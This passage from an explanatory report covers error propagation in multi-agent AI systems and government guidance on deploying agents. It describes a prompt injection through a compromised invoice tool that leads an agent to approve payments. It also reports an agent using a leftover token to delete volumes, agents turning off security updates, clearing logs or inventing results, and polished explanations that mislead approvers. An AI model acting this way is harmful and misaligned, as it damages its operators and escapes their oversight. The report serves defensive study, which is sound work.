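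These figures are estimates, from the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that the groups failed 17 or 4 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues also define a simpler measure, the group's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of the table gives this ratio, calculated from the average success rates.

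| Arrangement | Error amplification in the record of the run | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and direct exchange | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Groups with a coordinator did better than groups of independent agents, but on average no better than a single agent. Debating groups had a higher error amplification figure than coordinated groups, but succeeded slightly more often. After accounting for other measures of coordination, the researchers found no significant link between error amplification and performance.

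The independent groups also had an unusually weak design. The software joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The result therefore shows the harm of having no check, but it does not show that a coordinator is better than a well-designed vote.

Coordinators were particularly good at restoring information that agents had left out. Such omissions occurred in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator and 24.1% with independent agents. But coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% with a coordinator alone to 12.4% when the agents could also communicate directly.

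The effect of a coordinator varied widely between tasks, which averages across all tasks do not show. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could examine regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator could compare the results. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, a coordinator reduced the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The group assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

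Groups generally helped little when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this threshold still holds, groups will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. The study used models from 2025, so current ones may also coordinate better.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agents that correct one another should make a group more reliable, but reading one another's answers also makes them less independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by comparing three copies of a model that debated a question with three copies that each reconsidered it alone for the same number of rounds. It repeated this comparison for three models of modest size.

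With two of the models, debate was about one point more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' first answers, and the gain was inconclusive with the third. But debate made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than when agents reconsidered alone. When two agents agreed at first and the third did not, debates that ended in agreement settled on the majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. That helps when the majority is right, but when it is wrong, the group loses the third agent's disagreement, which was the only sign of a possible error.

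Batra and colleagues measure how independent three agents are as a number of effective voters, 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. Independent agents have ρ = 0 and count as three voters. If ρ is 0.9, they count as about 1.07. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after the agents reconsidered alone. An operator who sees three agents agree after a long debate therefore has little more evidence than one agent's opinion would provide.

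Reading the debate may not reveal why an agent changed its answer. When agents based on Qwen3.5-9B changed their answers during a debate, researchers could obtain the new answer before the agent had written any reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. The agent may therefore have made its decision when it read the others' messages, and the arguments it then wrote may only justify that decision.

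Debate can also spoil correct answers. In one set of debates between small models in *SLMJury* (2026), the agent that was right gave in to the others in 35% to 40% of the cases where they initially disagreed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers gave AI judges either well-founded or false beliefs before a debate. Each group moved further towards what it already believed, so the judges with well-founded beliefs became 4.0 to 7.9 points more accurate and those with false beliefs became 1.7 to 12.6 points less accurate.

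Using different models seems an obvious way to make checks more independent, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each checker accepts 10% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If ρ is 0.36, about 4.2% do.

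Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families when they used the models' internal activity to judge claims. In the example, using checkers from different families would reduce the shared mistakes only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing both checkers with ones that accept 5% of false claims would reduce them to 2.0%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. In the actual tests, pairs from different families accepted slightly fewer of the same false claims with one method of reading the activity (8.9% instead of 9.8%) and slightly more with another (8.9% instead of 8.4%). An operator should therefore look for an accurate checker before looking for one from a different family.

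Larger panels have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. Better models may not remove the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models reach near-total agreement and correct few errors.

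Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. This test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in the models' answers. It missed the rest because those answers were wrong but consistent. For example, a model that reads the wholesaler's date the American way will accept that the price rises on 4 March and reject that it rises on 3 April, so it doesn't contradict itself.

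### When a group helps

Agents are most likely to correct one another when only some of them have received the error and the others can compare it with a separate source. Correction is also more likely when the task divides naturally into parts or when an agent sees several versions of the same answer. Agents are more likely to share a mistake when they all rely on one source or the same model, when most of them are wrong at the start, or when they debate until they agree. For the wholesaler, one program that compared the new prices with the supplier's next invoice would help more than three more agents reading the same letter.

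Most of these experiments ended with an answer, which later agents could replace without lasting harm. In a live system, an agent may act before the others correct it. If the researcher in the made-up chain had already changed the prices in a database, the checker could put the right date in the final report while the wrong prices stayed in the database. REPA would record a smaller error in the text, but the wholesaler would still pay too much.

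Kim and colleagues' tasks come closer to real work because the agents used tools, but a mistake in a test environment harms no customer or supplier. Their results on the planning task also suggest that dividing work can be harmful when each step depends on the one before. Operators who want several agents to check a decision should have them check it before any of them acts. For example, three agents can vote on which date the supplier meant, but the vote is of little use once each has updated the order table.

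## What five governments' cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five governments released joint advice on the use of AI agents (CISA, 2026). Two of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, are American. The other four belong to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to keep records that would let them defend how they reduced the risks.

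The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which all six agencies wrote, contains more than a hundred recommendations for governments, businesses and operators of critical infrastructure. Two are much stricter than the rest: organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For now, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

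The agencies describe five kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | People build or connect the system insecurely | An agent keeps using a permission that the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | To maximise uptime, an agent turns off security updates that require a restart |
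| Structure | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent's invented result becomes the next agent's input |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents with separate logs contribute to a wrong payment |

One incident can involve several of these. At PocketOS, the token granted too much access, Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, and the agent chose a destructive remedy for a minor fault.

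### Broad access, granted once

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an agent that approves purchases and deals with suppliers. To avoid delays, an organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. A payment agent might accept its approval of a purchase without looking for the original order.

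An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, such as one that turns invoices into text. The tool can't make payments, so nobody thinks of it as powerful, but its output goes straight into the agent's input. The attacker can add a sentence to that output asking the agent to approve a payment or change a contract, and the agent has permission to do both. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

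The logs look legitimate, which delays detection. They record that the procurement agent approved a payment, which is its job. To find the attack, someone would have to ask why the agent approved that payment and trace the reason back to the tool.

A later review could have narrowed the procurement agent's permissions. It might still have missed that other agents had begun to rely on the procurement agent, because that dependence would appear only in those agents' settings.

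### Invented output accepted as true

The agencies' structural scenario starts without an attacker. Some agents plan, some retrieve information and some carry out actions, and they hand work to one another with little checking. A small flaw in how they coordinate makes them keep replanning and passing on vague subtasks. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail. Agents then make up output, and the agents that depend on them accept it as true.

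In this state, an agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. The instructions compromise another agent, false information spreads further and sensitive data becomes accessible.

The procurement and structural examples are both hypothetical, and the agencies don't estimate how likely either is. The structural one needs many things to go wrong in turn, so the complete chain is probably rare. There is better evidence for the first half of the chain. Wang and colleagues judged that about a quarter of the failed runs they traced began with an invented fact, result or tool input, and Magentic-One's harness turned a crash into what looked like a normal answer. The first half alone can cause damage, since an invented stock level can lead to a real order.

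Most of the agencies' scenarios involve an attacker or a malicious insider, but nobody attacked PocketOS or the Philadelphia police. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, authenticating all messages between agents and signing commands. These measures make it hard for an outsider to impersonate an agent, but they don't stop a genuine agent from passing on a wrong date, because a signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, not that the message is true.

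### How each measure limits the damage

The agencies advise giving an agent only the access its job requires, a rule known as least privilege, to limit what an error can affect. They add that credentials should expire when the job is done. PocketOS's agent found a token that someone had created for managing web addresses and left in a file. If the token had expired once the addresses were working, the agent could not have used it. Short-lived credentials therefore protect even an operator who has forgotten which ones exist, provided that the agent cannot issue itself new ones. The agencies also advise against letting agents change their own privileges.

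If agents are restricted to low-risk tasks, even a complete failure should do little harm. However, the risk depends on what an agent can reach as well as on its task. The PocketOS agent, for example, was working in a staging environment, which sounds safe. The agencies therefore also want controls that stop an agent from moving from approved low-risk work into something riskier.

Widening access in stages lets an operator learn about an agent while its errors cost little. Suppose an agent pays invoices and, unknown to the operator, gets 1% of them wrong. If it can pay at most £100 at a time, 300 invoices will produce about three errors, costing at most about £300 in total. With a limit of £10,000, the same three errors could cost £30,000. Users of Claude Code already widen access as they gain experience, but the agencies want evaluation results to determine when access grows or shrinks.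 Someone still has to find the errors, because an operator who never compares payments with invoices will see 300 apparent successes and raise the limit.

Checking an agent's permissions before each action prevents it from relying on an outdated check. In the agencies' customer support scenario, the system checks an agent's permissions at start-up and then reuses the result. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can still use sensitive account functions that should require a new check each time. The agencies recommend sending every request to a central program that allows or refuses it under the current rules. If that program checks only whether the procurement agent may approve payments, it will still allow the attacker's payment. To catch it, the program must also compare the payment with something else, such as the original order.

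Separating agents makes it harder for a problem to spread. The agencies suggest distinct roles, such as a "Reader" that gathers information and an "Actuator" that makes changes. If a supplier's letter contains a hidden instruction, the Reader has no power to carry it out. But the two still have to communicate, so the Reader can pass a misread date to the Actuator. A check at the handoff can catch the mistake only if the Reader also passes on the supplier's original wording.

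In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad write access and does both. The agencies therefore advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. Because the agent cannot write to logs, the harness or a separate service has to record what it does.

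The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent takes it. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If PocketOS's agent really guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, it would not have flagged the deletion for approval.

The agencies also recommend preparing for recovery by having a way to return to an earlier version of the agent that behaved well, and by testing incident procedures in advance. Operators also need a way to reverse the agent's changes to other systems. Testing can reveal false assumptions in the plan. PocketOS could have deleted an unimportant volume as a test and learned that this also deleted the volume's backups.

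The agencies recommend using System-Theoretic Process Analysis to find weaknesses before they cause harm. Leveson, one of the critics of Perrow's theory, helped develop the method. For every important action in a system, an analyst asks whether it could do harm if someone failed to take it, took it when they shouldn't, took it at the wrong time or stopped it too soon. In the coffee wholesaler's case, the danger is that the price changes at the wrong time. The analyst then asks what would reveal a wrong date. The supplier's letter would, but nobody consulted it again after the agent had read it.

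Many of these ideas are older than today's agents. OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed seven practices, including checking whether an agent suits the task, restricting its actions, requiring human approval for some of them, monitoring it automatically and keeping the ability to shut it down. OpenAI presented the practices as a starting point and listed open questions about them. The agencies give much more detail on credentials and separating systems, and they are firmer about which tasks to avoid.

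### Cascading failures as a risk of their own

The agencies discuss the spread of errors mainly as one of several structural risks. OWASP (2025), a community of software security specialists, gives it a separate entry, "cascading failures", in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Over 100 people contributed to the list, and its review board included representatives of the European Commission and NIST, the US standards institute.

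The entry covers how a problem spreads and grows, whatever started it. Separating spread from cause is useful because the same barrier may stop an attacker's instruction, a faulty tool's output or an honest mistake.

*Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025), an early draft of the entry, describes a planning agent that invents the claim "Finance approved mass refunds". Another agent accepts the claim and processes thousands of refunds. Henderson and Nagpal recommend an independent policy engine, a program that checks each planned action against fixed rules before it is carried out. In this case, the engine could check the finance department's own records for the approval and refuse the refunds if it found none. They later added that correcting bad data may not stop a cascade, because agents may already have saved plans based on it.

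*Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM*, a summary from the security training company SecureFlag, lists some remedies that are more specific than the agencies' advice. They include quotas and "circuit breakers", which halt the work when it reaches a limit. Another is to replay an agent's recent actions in an isolated copy of the system before giving it wider permissions. The wholesaler could use this to test each stage of access, rerunning last month's work under the proposed permissions to see what the agent would have changed.

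The warning signs in the summary are rapid spread, repeated identical requests and agents that keep triggering one another. They fit the thousands of refunds but not the wholesaler's mistake, which came from a single valid command. A quota based on the wholesaler's earlier price changes could have caught it, since the command altered 412 rows, far more than it should have.

### Objections to the advice

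Many organisations already use agents for work that the agencies advise against. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, but advise using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company whose agents already handle customer records may conclude this advice is unrealistic and ignore the rest. The agencies also don't compare agents with employees, who make mistakes in the same work.

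The agencies intend the limit to apply only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but they don't explain how anyone would recognise that point. An operator can also make many tasks less risky by changing them. For example, the wholesaler's agent could put its proposed prices in a separate table, and an employee could compare them with the letter before they reached live orders. This would be slower, but the agent would still do most of the work. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is necessary, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

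Human approval can become routine, as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code suggests. According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), OWASP's list also warns of agents whose polished, confident explanations mislead people into approving errors. The agencies advise reserving approval for actions where an error would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, so a reviewer might see two requests a day instead of two hundred. Fewer requests should help, but probably not enough, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

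Reviewers also need something to compare a request with. They will probably approve a request to "update coffee prices" without much thought. They are more likely to notice the mistake if the request reads "change 412 orders dated 4 March or later", with the supplier's sentence underneath. The harness should take those details from the actual command rather than from the agent's summary, which may repeat the mistake.

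The agencies want records of an agent's prompts, tool calls, reasoning, decisions and actions, but they concede that such logs are often repetitive and loosely structured. The logs can also be too long for a person to read in full. If an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, reading them all takes more than five hours. Reading a random sample of 100 takes about 17 minutes, but if only one of the 2,000 calls is wrong, the sample has a 5% chance of including it.

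The agencies suggest combining human review with automated analysis and prioritising cases where a safeguard blocked something. A silent error triggers no safeguard, so this kind of review would probably miss it. Complete logs are still worth keeping because they help people work out what happened once they know something is wrong. Anthropic found most of its models' unintended actions on real websites by reviewing old transcripts.

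The agencies cite no trials showing how much their recommendations reduce harm, and they don't rank the recommendations by effect, so a small company can't tell which to adopt first. One reason is that existing evaluations, the agencies write, can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

Some measures, such as giving an agent a token that can't delete a volume, hardly need a trial because they work however the agent behaves. Measures that rely on someone or something recognising an error need much more evidence. For example, the agencies recommend that redundant agents check one another's output and that several agents approve decisions of moderate importance. But agents that share a model or a source often share its mistakes, and Wang and colleagues compared remedies without testing any of them in practice.

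Researchers could test a safeguard by planting the same errors in two copies of an office system, only one of which has the safeguard, and counting how many errors cause damage in each. Until someone runs such trials, it makes sense to start with safeguards that work even if nobody notices the error.

### Who would be liable

The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their own policies, but this advice is not law. In the US Congress, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On 4 December 2026 it was still a draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its sponsors had released an outline for comment on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara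 Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by outsiders (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The Philadelphia police would presumably count as a third party if a false tip harmed them. Whether the wholesaler would is less clear, because it set the agent to work itself.
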